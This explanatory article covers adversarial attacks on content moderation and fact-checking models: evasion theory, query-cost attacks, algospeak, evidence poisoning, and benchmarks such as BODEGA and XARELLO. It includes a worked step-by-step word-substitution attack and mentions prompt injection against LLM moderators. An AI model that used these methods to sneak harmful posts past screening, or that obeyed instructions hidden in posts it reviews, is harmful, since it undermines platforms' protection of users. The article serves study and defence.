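# Adversarial Attacks on Fact-Checking and Content Moderation Models

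## How platforms screen posts and what an attack on screening is

Content moderation is deciding which posts a social media platform removes, labels, shows to fewer people or leaves alone. Users publish far more than any staff could read, so platforms use machine-learning models to do most of the initial screening for hate speech, scams, spam and false claims. An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make such a model fail, for example by respelling an insult, planting a false document where a fact-checking system will find it, or arranging fake reactions around a post. The problem dates back to spam filters and differs from ordinary error because attackers adapt.

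Researchers have made many such attacks work in laboratories, but it is much less clear how well that success predicts harm on social media. This depends on how screening works in practice, specifically what an attacker can observe and who or what reviews a post after a model misjudges it.

### One post, from upload to label

A user might post a photograph of the Eiffel Tower with the caption "Tallest structure in France, and I'll fight anyone who says otherwise." The claim is false, since the Millau Viaduct is a few metres taller, but the post is harmless and the threat is a joke. Platforms differ in the order and detail of their checks, but they would screen this post roughly as follows.

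The platform compares the upload with material it has already judged. For images and videos, it can use a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint that should stay nearly the same after small edits such as resizing. If the fingerprint is close enough to one on a list of banned images, the platform can block the post without a new review. A tourist's photograph matches nothing on the list, so the post goes on to the next check.

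A classifier, a model that assigns posts to categories such as hateful or acceptable, then gives the caption a score. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the platform sets two cut-offs, or thresholds, for threats. It removes anything above 0.9 and sends anything between 0.6 and 0.9 to a human reviewer. The caption might score 0.7 because it contains the words "I'll fight anyone". A reviewer then recognises the joke and leaves the post up.

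Screening can leave up a post that breaks the rules (a missed violation) or take down an acceptable one (a wrongful removal). Avoiding both errors is hard. Suppose 10,000 of a million posts break the rules, and a classifier flags 90 percent of those and 1 percent of the rest. It catches 9,000 violations and misses 1,000, but it also flags 9,900 acceptable posts, which are more than half of everything it flags. Researchers often report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flagged items that are correct (here 48 percent) with the share of true cases found (here 90 percent). The F1 here is 0.62. A higher threshold would flag fewer acceptable posts but miss more violations.

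The claim about the tower goes through a different process. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, has described how this worked in its partnership with Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta identified posts, and the fact-checkers chose claims from them, did their own reporting using primary sources, interviews and data, and rated the claims. Meta then showed posts rated false or misleading to fewer people and notified users who had shared them.

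In Community Notes, the main alternative, volunteer users write short notes and other volunteers rate them. The platform displays a note only when raters who usually disagree find it helpful. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) points out that a note on Meta's platforms does not reduce a post's reach and applies only to that post. Every copy needs its own note and ratings, whereas automated systems immediately extend a fact-check label to copies of the debunked claim. Mündges compares the roughly 50,000 notes that Meta's American contributors produced in a year and a half with the 49.3 million pieces of content that carried a fact-check label in the European Union in 2025.

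Those totals count different things. One debunked claim can put a label on thousands of copies, so the gap is a poor measure of how many separate falsehoods each system caught. The difference matters a lot for evasion, though. To escape a label that spreads to copies, someone has to alter the post enough to defeat the matching. Under a system of notes, they can repost the original unchanged, and the new copy starts without a note.

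### From claim to verdict

Automated fact-checking uses software to do some or all of a fact-checker's work. In their survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) divide it into four stages. Claim detection picks out statements that can be checked and are important enough to check. A statement about the "tallest structure in France" is checkable, unlike "I'll fight anyone." Evidence retrieval searches documents for passages relevant to the claim. Verdict prediction compares the claim with those passages to reach a verdict. Justification production, which only some systems attempt, explains the verdict.

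FEVER, one of the most widely used test collections in the field, allows three verdicts: supported, refuted and not enough information. Other systems use a plain true or false, or a finer scale of truthfulness.

Errors at one stage carry into the next. If claim detection skips the caption, no later stage can correct the omission, and if retrieval returns the wrong page, the verdict will be based on that page. For example, the survey by Liu and colleagues uses almost the same claim about the Eiffel Tower and offers as refuting evidence the Paris office block Tour First, which is about 100 metres shorter than the tower. The verdict of "refuted" would still be correct, but its justification would be false, and a user who checked it would have good reason to distrust the label. FEVER's scoring guards against this by giving credit for a correct "supported" or "refuted" verdict only if the system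 has also found the right evidence.

### What counts as an attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model misjudges it while people still understand it as before. Let f(x) be the classifier's score for a post x, and let t be the threshold for removal. When the classifier catches a rule-breaking post x, f(x) is above t. The attacker looks for a version x′ that has the same meaning to a human reader but for which f(x′) is below t.

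*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) describes a hate speech filter that passes abuse as acceptable content. The paper sorts alterations by the size of the unit changed. In the Eiffel Tower caption, a character-level change would swap two letters in "tallest", a word-level change would replace the word with "highest", and a sentence-level change would rephrase the whole line. Attackers can also combine levels.

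The condition about human readers is called meaning preservation, and much of the dispute over laboratory results is about it. If an edit changes "tallest" to "oldest", the post makes a new claim, so a different verdict is not an error. Liu and colleagues count an attack as effective only if the altered claim also stays fluent and keeps its correct label, because otherwise the failure may show only that the model handles noise poorly. That rule is sensible for research on reasoning, but a scammer can use a clumsy, misspelt message as long as the victim can read it.

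Studies usually summarise their results as an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that make the model give a wrong answer and pass the study's test for preserved meaning. Suppose a researcher alters 200 posts, the classifier gets 120 of them wrong, and human readers find that 30 of those 120 have lost their original meaning. The success rate is 90 out of 200, or 45 percent, compared with 60 percent without the check on meaning.

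The rate also depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker can inspect the model's internals, including its parameters and its loss function, the formula that measures how wrong an output is. The attacker can then calculate which changes to the input would increase the loss fastest. Alsmadi and colleagues explain that this is harder with text than with images, because an attacker can brighten a pixel very slightly but can only replace a letter or leave it unchanged. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only inputs and outputs, and relies on rules of thumb or on repeated queries, each of which submits one input to see the model's answer. An attacker who can't make enough queries can use transfer, which means developing the altered post against one model, perhaps a free one on a home computer, and then using it on another.

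Most of the attacks on claims that Liu and colleagues review assume black-box access to the verdict stage. This access is usually much better than what an ordinary user has. In the laboratory, an attacker gets an immediate answer to every query, often with a score, and is never banned. A person posting on a platform may learn only whether the post stayed up, perhaps hours later, and may lose the account by trying too often.

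Alsmadi and colleagues distinguish targeted attacks, where the attacker wants one particular wrong output, from untargeted attacks, where any error will do. A person spreading a false claim rarely needs the verdict "supported". A verdict of "not enough information" is often sufficient, because it gives the platform no grounds for labeling the post.

### The post, the evidence, the social signals and the reviewers

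Rewriting the post is only one way to attack screening. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four layers where manipulation can happen: the content, the social context in which it spreads, the evidence, and the workflow that turns these into a judgement. These layers correspond closely to four targets of attack.

An attacker could leave the Eiffel Tower caption unchanged and publish web pages that give a false height for the Millau Viaduct. This is evidence poisoning, which means planting or altering documents that a fact-checking system will retrieve or learn from. The attacker could also manipulate the social signals around the post. Some false-news detectors use comments, shares and the accounts behind them as clues, so many fake users agreeing with the caption may change the result.

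The remaining target is the reviewers, both software and human. An LLM moderator is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that a platform has instructed or trained to judge whether posts break its rules. In an attack called prompt injection, a post contains text written to look like an instruction to that model. Organised users can try to mislead human reviewers with false reports, or vote down an accurate note. The categories overlap because an injected instruction is part of the post but is meant to affect the reviewer.

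Researchers have studied some of these targets more than others. Liu and colleagues count 38 attacks on claims and 13 on evidence. Wei and colleagues find that research on language models as the weak point in verification has grown recently but is still limited compared with research on their misuse. A long list of successful rewording attacks therefore reflects what researchers have chosen to study, and is poor evidence that rewording is the most common or most damaging method on a platform.

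### Evasion and coded speech

Algospeak is the usual name for coded words, spellings or symbols that users adopt to avoid automated moderation. Many people who use it aren't trying to hide prohibited content. Someone might write "unalive" instead of "suicide" in a post about a friend who died because they fear a classifier will remove the post, even though it may break no rule. A person encouraging self-harm can use the same word for the same reason.

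These two writers use the same technique but differ in whether the content of their posts breaks the platform's rules. On a strict reading, the mourner's post is not an adversarial example, because the model that lets it through has reached the right result. Counting coded words on a platform is therefore not the same as counting attacks. Meta (2026) says that its newer systems can adapt to fast-changing code words, emoji meanings and slang. But a system that learns that "unalive" means suicide, and learns nothing about how people talk about grief, will remove more of the mourners' posts as well as more harmful ones.

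### Who does the screening at the end of 2026

For years, Meta used software to detect spam and abuse, while paid moderators from firms such as Accenture reviewed posts by hand, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta is now changing both its fact-checking and its moderation.

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States with Community Notes, a system already used on X, formerly Twitter. According to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026), Meta began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries in September 2026 as a step towards replacing professional fact-checkers there, but gave no timeline for the replacement. The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, objected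 that notes often rely on fact-checkers' work.

Meta's Community Notes are still few. In *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 notes from the month before the American midterm elections, and Meta reported an average of 240 a day. About a quarter concerned American politics, and many offered context or opinion where a professional would have checked a fact. In September, Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* that notes on Instagram covered 3 percent of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. The comparison uses only one site, but if overall coverage is close to that, most false posts have no note for their authors to evade.

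Eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 percent of all visible Community Notes on X in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to a count cited by Mündges. *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the design behind this, in which AI programs propose notes and human raters decide which ones the public sees. An attacker would therefore have to sway the raters.

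Language models increasingly review posts in content moderation. Meta said in March 2026 that over the next few years it would rely less on outside vendors and deploy more advanced AI, including in areas like scams and drug sales, where offenders keep changing their tactics. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts. By June, language models had taken over about half of the review requests that once went to people, according to *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news page 凤凰网科技 that cites the Financial Times. That report dates the change to 2026, but The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates it to 2025 and adds that Meta planned to pass 90 percent for some types of content by the end of the year. Meta trained the models partly on human reviewers' past decisions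 in appeals, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*.

Meta and its employees disagree about the results. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that "skeleton teams" remained and that the AI systems often removed acceptable posts and struggled particularly with languages other than English. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people and found 10 percent more violations. Both accounts may be accurate, because the systems could make fewer mistakes than people on average but more in some languages. Their average error rate could also be low even if they often fail on the small share of posts that someone has altered on purpose.

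## What theory says about searching for inputs that slip through

A classifier's error rate is an average over a set of test posts, but someone determined to publish a particular message isn't picking a post from that set at random. They can word the message in thousands of ways and need only one wording that the classifier misjudges.

### Average error and worst-case error

As before, let f(x) be the classifier's score for a post x, and t the threshold for removal. The ordinary miss rate is the share of rule-breaking posts for which f(x) is below t. Let N(x) be the set of all wordings that mean the same as x to a human reader, including x itself. The worst-case miss rate is the share of rule-breaking posts for which at least one wording in N(x) scores below t. It can't be lower than the ordinary rate, and it may be far higher. A classifier that misses 2 percent of rule-breaking posts as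 originally written could still miss at least one wording of every such post.

Ordinary testing rarely reveals these blind spots, because strange wordings are rare in the data researchers collect. But a blind spot helps only an attacker who can find it, and most of the theory concerns how much effort the search takes.

### Fifty attempts and the risk of a ban

Suppose each rewrite of a message has a 2 percent chance of getting past the classifier, independently of the others. The chance that 50 rewrites all fail is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 percent. A classifier that catches 98 percent of rewrites therefore has about a 64 percent chance of missing at least one of the 50.

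Real attempts aren't independent, so the estimate can be too high or too low. Rewrites of one message have a lot in common. If the classifier reacts to a web address that every version has to contain, the fiftieth attempt will probably fail for the same reason as the first. In the extreme case, 2 percent of messages pass in any wording and the rest pass in none, so 50 attempts are no more likely to succeed than one.

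But attackers learn from failure. If each blocked attempt raised the next one's chance of success by one percentage point, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds would be about 49 percent, compared with 18 percent without learning. Only experiments can measure how often repeated rewriting works against a given classifier.

The calculation also assumes that failed attempts have no consequences. Suppose each blocked attempt has a 10 percent chance of getting the account banned. Each attempt then has a 2 percent chance of passing, a 9.8 percent chance of ending in a ban and an 88.2 percent chance of leaving the attacker free to try again. The attacker continues until an attempt passes or the account is banned, so the chance of ever succeeding with that account is 2 / (2 + 9.8), or about 17 percent. Being willing to keep trying doesn't raise this chance, since the average account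 gets only eight or nine attempts.

Extra accounts do help. With six of them, the chance of at least one success is back up to 67 percent, so how much an account penalty deters people depends heavily on how easily they can open another account.

### Spam filters and the first formal game

Researchers first worked on this problem for email. Early spam filters often used naive Bayes, a simple statistical method that adds up evidence from individual words. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) recounts that these filters did well until spammers began inserting words typical of ordinary mail and breaking up suspicious words with punctuation. Filter makers adapted, and spammers found new tricks. Methods for data that drifts over time didn't fit, because spammers were changing the data in response to the filter.

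Dalvi and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game between Classifier and Adversary. A naive Bayes filter gives each word a weight based on how much more often it appears in spam than in legitimate mail, and blocks a message if the weights add up to more than a threshold. Adversary earns a fixed reward if the spam gets through, but each change to a message carries a penalty, since a spammer gains nothing from an advertisement edited until it no longer sells the product. Adversary's best strategy is to find the set of changes with the smallest total penalty that brings the sum of the weights below the threshold, and to make them only if that penalty is less than the reward.

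For each incoming message, Classifier then adds up the probabilities of every spam message that Adversary would have turned into it. A message with an unusual number of innocent words may look suspicious, because disguised spam would look like that.

The model assumes that both players know each other's costs and rewards, and that Adversary also knows the filter's weights. It also assumes that Adversary believes the filter doesn't account for tampering, that Classifier believes Adversary plays perfectly, and that nobody has tampered with the training data.

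Dalvi and colleagues tested the model on 2,893 messages from a linguistics mailing list, 481 of them spam. The plain filter missed 94 spam messages (20 percent). When Adversary could add up to 20 words to each, the same filter missed all 481, while the filter that anticipated the attack missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When Adversary replaced words with synonyms instead, the filter that anticipated the attack missed 164 and the plain filter missed 408.

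The 93 is impressive, but it comes from a contest against exactly the opponent the filter was designed to face. When the researchers let both sides keep adapting, in the version where Adversary adds words, the filter's performance never settled and swung back and forth between two levels. Words that spammers used heavily stopped working, so spammers dropped them, and the words then became useful again.

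### Learning a filter's weak points

Spammers rarely know a filter's weights. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how much an attacker could learn through queries alone. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and can submit any other message to see the result. The attacker also knows which features the filter might use, such as the presence of particular words, and assigns a penalty to each departure from the ideal sales pitch. The attacker tries to find the message with the lowest penalty that still passes, or one with nearly as low a penalty, while keeping the number of queries manageable as the number of features rises.

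Finding a message that slips through a filter is easier than copying the filter. Standard learning theory asks for a rule that gives the right answer on most examples, whereas an attacker needs only one good example. Lowd and Meek proved a case of this for linear filters, which add up weights as naive Bayes does. If each word is either present or absent, working out whether a given word can ever affect the result is NP-complete, meaning no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Yet if every changed word counts equally, an attacker can always find a passing message with at most twice the minimum number of changes, using a manageable number of queries.

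Some classifiers do resist this kind of search. If a filter passed only two messages, and the attacker started with the one less useful to them, they could find the other only by luck or exhaustive search. But nobody could use such a filter, because it would block nearly all legitimate mail.

Lowd and Meek also tried their method on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. In more than half of the successful runs, the disguised message's cost was at most 17 percent above the minimum. The method needed many queries, with medians between about 9,000 and 261,000 depending on the filter and the list of words the attacker tried. The first step failed in 16 percent of runs against one filter and 28 percent against the other.

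Those queries disguised a single message. A spammer would prefer a reusable method, so Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, looked for lists of innocent words that would help almost any spam get through. They compared naive Bayes with maximum entropy, which sets the weights differently. The table gives the number of added words that would get half of the blocked spam past each filter.

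| Attacker's method | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| No queries, words common in ordinary English but rare in spam | 112 words | 149 words |
| About 3,000 to 4,000 queries | 59 words | 20 words |
| About 62,000 to 69,000 queries | 29 words | 9 words |

In normal use, the maximum entropy filter missed 31 percent less spam. It was also slightly harder to fool without queries. But it put very large weights on some words. An attacker who could make queries found those words and needed far fewer of them than against the other filter, so ranking the filters by ordinary accuracy would have favored the one more vulnerable to this attack.

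When a list is reusable, the number of test messages worth sending also depends on the scale of the attack. Lowd and Meek point out that 100,000 test messages are reasonable for a campaign of 10 million emails, while even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. Reusing the list further undermines the assumption of independence, because the first success makes thousands of others likely.

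Filter makers can respond by retraining. In a trial by Lowd and Meek, the strongest word lists got 87 percent of previously blocked spam past a naive Bayes filter and 99.9 percent past a maximum entropy filter. After retraining on attacked messages, both filters blocked about as much as they had originally. Retraining favours the defender only as long as it is faster than finding new words, which Lowd and Meek assumed and said they hoped was true.

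### When the rules are public

In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) model a designer who expects manipulation and publishes the classifier anyway, whereas Dalvi and colleagues started with a filter designed without regard to an opponent and then repaired it. The designer, called Jury, commits to a classifier f. The person being classified, called Contestant, has true features x but may then present different features y at a cost c(x, y). Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so Contestant will change a rejection into an acceptance whenever the cost is less than 2. Jury's payoff is the share of people whom f classifies correctly according to their original features.

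Contestant need not be malicious. Hardt and colleagues' first example is a school that uses the number of books at home to predict success, which leads parents to buy books that nobody reads.

Their main positive result is for costs that are "separable", meaning that

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}.

Each state has a price, and Contestant pays the difference to move from one to another. Jury then only has to choose one cut-off price, which an efficient algorithm can do almost perfectly from labelled examples. Suppose accounts with at least 100 real followers are nearly always honest, and anyone will buy up to 50 fake followers to avoid a spam label. Jury should require 150 followers, because only accounts that started with at least 100 can reach that number. This classifies accounts correctly, but many honest users now have to buy followers to pass, and Jury's payoff doesn't include that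 burden.

For general cost functions, Hardt and colleagues proved that even getting close to the best possible classifier is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problem above. This holds even if Jury knows the correct label for everyone. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that no efficient method can find even a local optimum, a classifier that no small change would improve, unless two classes of problem that most experts think are different are the same. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), people have only beliefs about which classifier they face, and finding the designer's best choice of what to reveal is also NP-hard in general.

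These theorems concern worst cases. For some populations and cost functions, no efficient designer can succeed, but a real platform's problem may be much easier. Hardt and colleagues tried their algorithm on 7,076 reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. It did better than a standard classifier even with a small amount of manipulation and a deliberately inaccurate cost function. However, the researchers simulated the manipulation and chose the costs by judgement. For example, they assigned a high cost to removing a web address, because the spam would lose its purpose, and a low cost to adding words.

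Platforms often keep the details of their classifiers secret to prevent gaming. Hardt and colleagues call this secrecy fragile, because details leak and outsiders can learn about a classifier from its decisions, as Lowd and Meek's attacker does.

### The price of a blocked attempt

Lowd and Meek counted every query equally, and so did most later research on black-box attacks. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argued that this is the wrong measure for content moderation. Uploading a harmless photograph costs almost nothing, whereas a query that the classifier flags as bad may cost the attacker an account. They proposed the formula

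cost = (all queries × base cost) + (flagged queries × extra cost of a flag).

By this measure, existing attacks on image classifiers did poorly. In tests of six attack set-ups, 50 to 84 percent of the queries were flagged.

The main reason was the way they searched. If 1,000 steps gradually change a harmless image into a forbidden one, the classifier's boundary lies somewhere between them. The quickest way to find it is to test the middle, discard half of the range and repeat. That takes about ten queries, but around half of them are flagged. Moving one step at a time from the harmless end could take 1,000 queries, but only the last one is flagged. An attacker who accepts two flags can take large steps first and small ones afterwards, and needs at most about 63 queries. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle with the same structure, which is to find the highest floor from which an egg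 survives a fall while breaking as few eggs as possible.

Attacks redesigned on this principle needed 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flagged queries. Against a commercial detector of sexual images, Debenedetti and colleagues cut the typical number of flagged queries per image from 172 to 79 while making only 21 percent more queries overall. Viewers could see the changes but could still tell what the images showed. Other redesigned attacks were much less practical, making 350 to 1,420 times as many queries in total.

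The commercial service charged the same for every query and banned nobody. If each flag instead carried the 10 percent risk of a ban from the earlier example, the 79 flags needed to disguise one image would still use up about eight accounts on average, compared with 17 for the older attack.

Unflagged queries can also use up an attacker's accounts. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, illustrate this with X, where they put the limit at 2,400 posts a day and assume a ban after ten violations. An ordinary attack, with half of its queries flagged, would lose the account after about 20 posts. A stealthy attack might make a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. The flags would use up ten accounts, and the daily limit would require about 400 more if the attacker opened a new account each time they reached it. Salmani and colleagues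 designed a search that accounts for the burden of both flagged and unflagged queries, and it reduced the total burden by up to 40 percent in some settings.

These results are all for images. An attacker can't change text in such tiny steps, so the exact improvements may not carry over. Failed attempts are still risky with text, because a platform can ban someone for a sentence as easily as for a picture.

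### Being understood and being detected

The drawback of altering content is lost sales for spammers and visible distortion for image attackers. For people who use coded language in public posts, the main drawback is that readers may not understand it. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) model this problem in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*. Their definition of algospeak requires that the intended readers can still recover the meaning.

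Let d be the amount of alteration, U(d) the share of readers who still understand the post, and D(d) the chance that the classifier flags it. Fillies and colleagues propose that both fall along an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. For understanding, the formula is

U(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(α(d − β))),

where β is the point at which half of the readers are lost and α sets how suddenly it happens. A group with more shared background has a higher β. The writer chooses d to maximise U(d) × (1 − D(d)), which is roughly the share of the intended audience that the message both reaches and makes sense to.

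The result depends on whether detection or understanding falls first as more words are altered. Suppose the classifier's detection rate drops to half at two altered words and readers' understanding drops to half at four, with α = 1.5 for both. Altering three words is then the best choice, and the message gets through to about 67 percent of the audience. If the two thresholds are swapped, it gets through to at most about 3 percent.

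To test the curves, Fillies and colleagues wrote 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation and altered each one using seven strategies at five levels, producing 700 examples. Seven language models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Llama, then judged whether each sentence contained misinformation and tried to reconstruct the altered words. Detection fell significantly with more alteration in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and strategy, and reconstruction fell in 33. The sigmoid fitted the detection results well for most strategies but was less reliable for reconstruction.

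Simple respellings had little effect, because the models detected and reconstructed most of them. Code words had a large effect on both tasks. With four code words in a sentence, GPT-4o-mini missed the misinformation 80 percent of the time, but a single code word cut correct reconstruction to 40 percent. (The paper gives both 2.7 and 3.7 as the number of code words at which the model's detection falls to half. The lower figure fits the other results better.) For this model, code words were therefore in the unfavourable case, where the meaning is lost before detection fails.

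The experiment doesn't show that code words fail on people, because its readers were language models that had to recover almost exactly the original word. By that test, even paraphrasing makes a sentence hard to understand, though a person can understand "physician" without knowing that the writer first wrote "doctor". People also learn code words from each other over weeks, which the model includes through β but the experiment didn't measure. Studying how people actually use algospeak would require records of their posts. The detection results are also biased, because GPT-4o first confirmed that it could catch all 20 original sentences and then chose which words were most important to alter.

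### What the models leave out

Most of these models assign a penalty to each altered word or feature and add the penalties up, without accounting for meaning. But adding "not" reverses a claim, while ten other changes may leave it intact. A message with a low total penalty may therefore no longer do what its author wanted.

In these theoretical models, attackers who make queries also get clear answers from a classifier that stays the same. Real platforms give much poorer feedback and may retrain the classifier between attempts. Lowd and Meek left noisy and frequently retrained filters as open questions. The theoretical models also don't cover planted evidence, fake reactions or an LLM moderator that obeys an instruction hidden in a post.

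Another simplification is that each attacker works alone and calculates the best move. Many users copy a spelling that worked for someone else, so they don't have to make queries or risk bans to find one. The effort and risk of searching that would deter one person may therefore hardly matter to a community that shares what it finds.

The 64 percent and 17 percent in the opening example apply to someone who has decided to keep trying. The models don't estimate how many people make that decision, or how many users see a post that gets through.

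## Laboratory attacks on classifiers that read the text of a post

An attacker can change a message's letters, swap some of its words or rephrase it entirely to get it past a text classifier. Researchers have automated all three approaches and measured how often they work and how many queries they take. The results vary widely, partly because studies differ in how strictly they check that the altered text keeps its original meaning.

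### Letters, words and sentences

*Know Thine Enemy* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) gives the example of a classifier that recognises "Drinking orange juice causes DEATH!" as misleading but accepts it when "causes" is changed to "cuases" or "provokes". Language models break text into familiar pieces, and a misspelling can produce pieces that carry little meaning, although most people would barely notice it.

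Misspellings usually preserve a post's meaning, but they give the attacker few options. Rephrasing gives far more options but is more likely to change the claim by accident. Most of the research is on word-level attacks, which fall between the two in both respects.

### A search for replacement words

Most word-level attacks use a version of the same search. Suppose a classifier scores the orange juice claim 0.93 for being misleading, and the threshold is 0.5. The scores below are invented, but the steps are typical.

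1. **Rank the words.** The program hides one word at a time and queries the classifier. Without "DEATH" the score falls to 0.58, without "causes" to 0.71 and without "Drinking" to 0.80. The other two words hardly matter.
2. **Propose replacements.** Starting with the most influential word, a language model suggests others that would fit the gap. For "DEATH" it suggests "harm" and "joy".
3. **Check the meaning.** A second model compares each new sentence with the original. Both suggestions change the claim, so the program drops them and moves on to "causes", where "provokes" and "brings" are close enough.
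4. **Query the classifier.** The score is 0.64 with "provokes" and 0.75 with "brings".
5. **Keep the best version and repeat.** The program keeps "provokes" and tries "Consuming" in place of "Drinking". "Consuming orange juice provokes DEATH!" scores 0.46, so the classifier lets it through.

This search took nine queries, including one for the original sentence, and relied on exact scores. If the classifier had returned only "misleading" or "not misleading", hiding a single word would not have changed the output, and the program could not have ranked the words.

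### BODEGA, a common yardstick

Early studies of attacks on misinformation detectors nearly all used different data, classifiers and attacks, so nobody could compare their results. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, built a shared test called BODEGA, which has four tasks:

- recognising news articles from hyperpartisan outlets;
- recognising sentences that use propaganda techniques;
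- deciding whether evidence from Wikipedia supports or refutes a claim;
- recognising Twitter threads that begin with a rumour.

Each task has about 400 texts to attack. The targeted classifiers, usually called victims, were a BiLSTM (a small neural network), BERT (Google's 2018 language model), and two versions of Gemma (a newer Google model) with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters.

BODEGA scores each altered text with the formula

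BODEGA score = success × similarity of meaning × similarity of characters.

Success is 1 if the classifier changes its decision and 0 if it doesn't. A model called BLEURT estimates similarity of meaning on a scale from 0 to 1. Character similarity is 1 minus the number of single-character edits divided by the length of the longer text. Changing "causes" to "provokes" in the orange juice claim takes six edits in a text of 37 characters, which gives 0.84. If BLEURT rated similarity of meaning at 0.90, the score would be 0.75. An attack's overall score is the average for all the texts, with each failure counting as 0.

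The table gives results for one attack of each type on the fact-checking task, averaged over the four classifiers.

| Attack | What it changes | Decisions changed | Similarity of meaning | Similarity of characters | BODEGA score | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Characters | 31% | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 54 |
| BERT-ATTACK | Words | 83% | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 153 |
| SCPN | Sentences | 66% | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 12 |

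The effect of misspellings varies greatly between models. In later tests by Przybyła and colleagues, DeepWordBug, which misspells words, changed 53 percent of BERT's fact-checking decisions but only 9 percent of those by the smaller Gemma model. This fits the finding by Fillies and colleagues that language models can decode most simple respellings. Word substitution, however, changed more of Gemma's decisions (83 percent) than BERT's (77 percent).

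SCPN did badly mainly because its paraphrases changed the meaning, but the formula would also penalise a faithful paraphrase that shares few letters with the original, because its character score would be low. BODEGA therefore works reasonably well for comparing small edits but poorly for judging paraphrases.

Better classifiers were sometimes easier to fool. On the fact-checking task, the larger Gemma had an F1 of 0.97 and BERT had 0.94, but when attackers tried to pass off refuted claims as supported, the best attack scored 0.52 against Gemma and 0.41 against BERT.

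An attack's measured success also depends on the direction of the errors counted. BODEGA's main results count any changed decision, even from "reliable" to "unreliable", which is no use to someone spreading rumours. By that measure, rumour detection looked like the hardest task to attack. The best attack on BERT scored 0.20 and needed about 4,400 queries per thread. When Przybyła and colleagues counted only rumours that passed as reliable, the best score rose to 0.39 and the number of queries fell to 174.

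They also read 80 of the highest-scoring altered texts, 20 from each task, and judged that 82.5 percent had kept enough of the original meaning. The failures were mostly in rumours (8 of 20) and fact-checking (5 of 20). One attack that had been counted as a success changed "1986" to "1987" in a true claim about the release of the film *Hannah and Her Sisters*. This made the claim false, so the classifier was right to change its verdict. The lower-scoring attacks probably include a larger share of such mistakes.

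BODEGA gives attackers exact scores, unlimited queries and the classifier's training data, and lets them edit the whole input, including the Wikipedia evidence and other users' replies. Przybyła and colleagues point out that people do vandalise Wikipedia and reply from fake accounts, but that takes much more work than rewriting one's own post.

### Learning from earlier attempts, and searching harder

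XARELLO, a program that Przybyła and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns which replacements tend to work against a particular classifier, whereas an ordinary search starts from scratch with every text. During training, it receives a reward whenever a replacement moves the classifier's score towards the wrong answer, and it learns to predict which replacement will bring the largest reward. It then uses these predictions to choose replacements in new texts.

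XARELLO needed 7.4 queries per text against BERT on the fact-checking task, compared with 147 for BERT-ATTACK, and succeeded 99.5 percent of the time. Its developers argue that an attack that uses few queries is more realistic, because a platform might tolerate five similar messages in a row but not 133.

However, the 7.4 queries do not include those XARELLO made during practice. It went through 3,200 practice texts 20 times and made between 5 and 25 attempts at each text on each pass, for a total of between 320,000 and 1.6 million queries. Like Lowd and Meek's lists of innocent words, this much practice could be worthwhile for a large operation whose target stays the same for long enough, but it would be useless to one person with one post. Przybyła and colleagues have large operations in mind and give Russia's Internet Research Agency as an example.

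XARELLO was weaker on long news articles, where it changed 58 percent of BERT's decisions, compared with 97 percent for BERT-ATTACK. It also tended to replace parts of words, which produced non-words such as "hypoclipically" for "hypocritically". A hurried reader might miss that change, but many others made sentences ungrammatical.

*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) instead makes the search more thorough. The basic search keeps only the best replacement at each step, even if a different one would have led to a better result later. BeamAttack keeps many partly altered versions, usually between 10 and 60, and tries further changes to each. Once several versions fool the classifier, it chooses the one closest in meaning to the original. The 2025 extension can also delete a word or leave an influential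 word unchanged.

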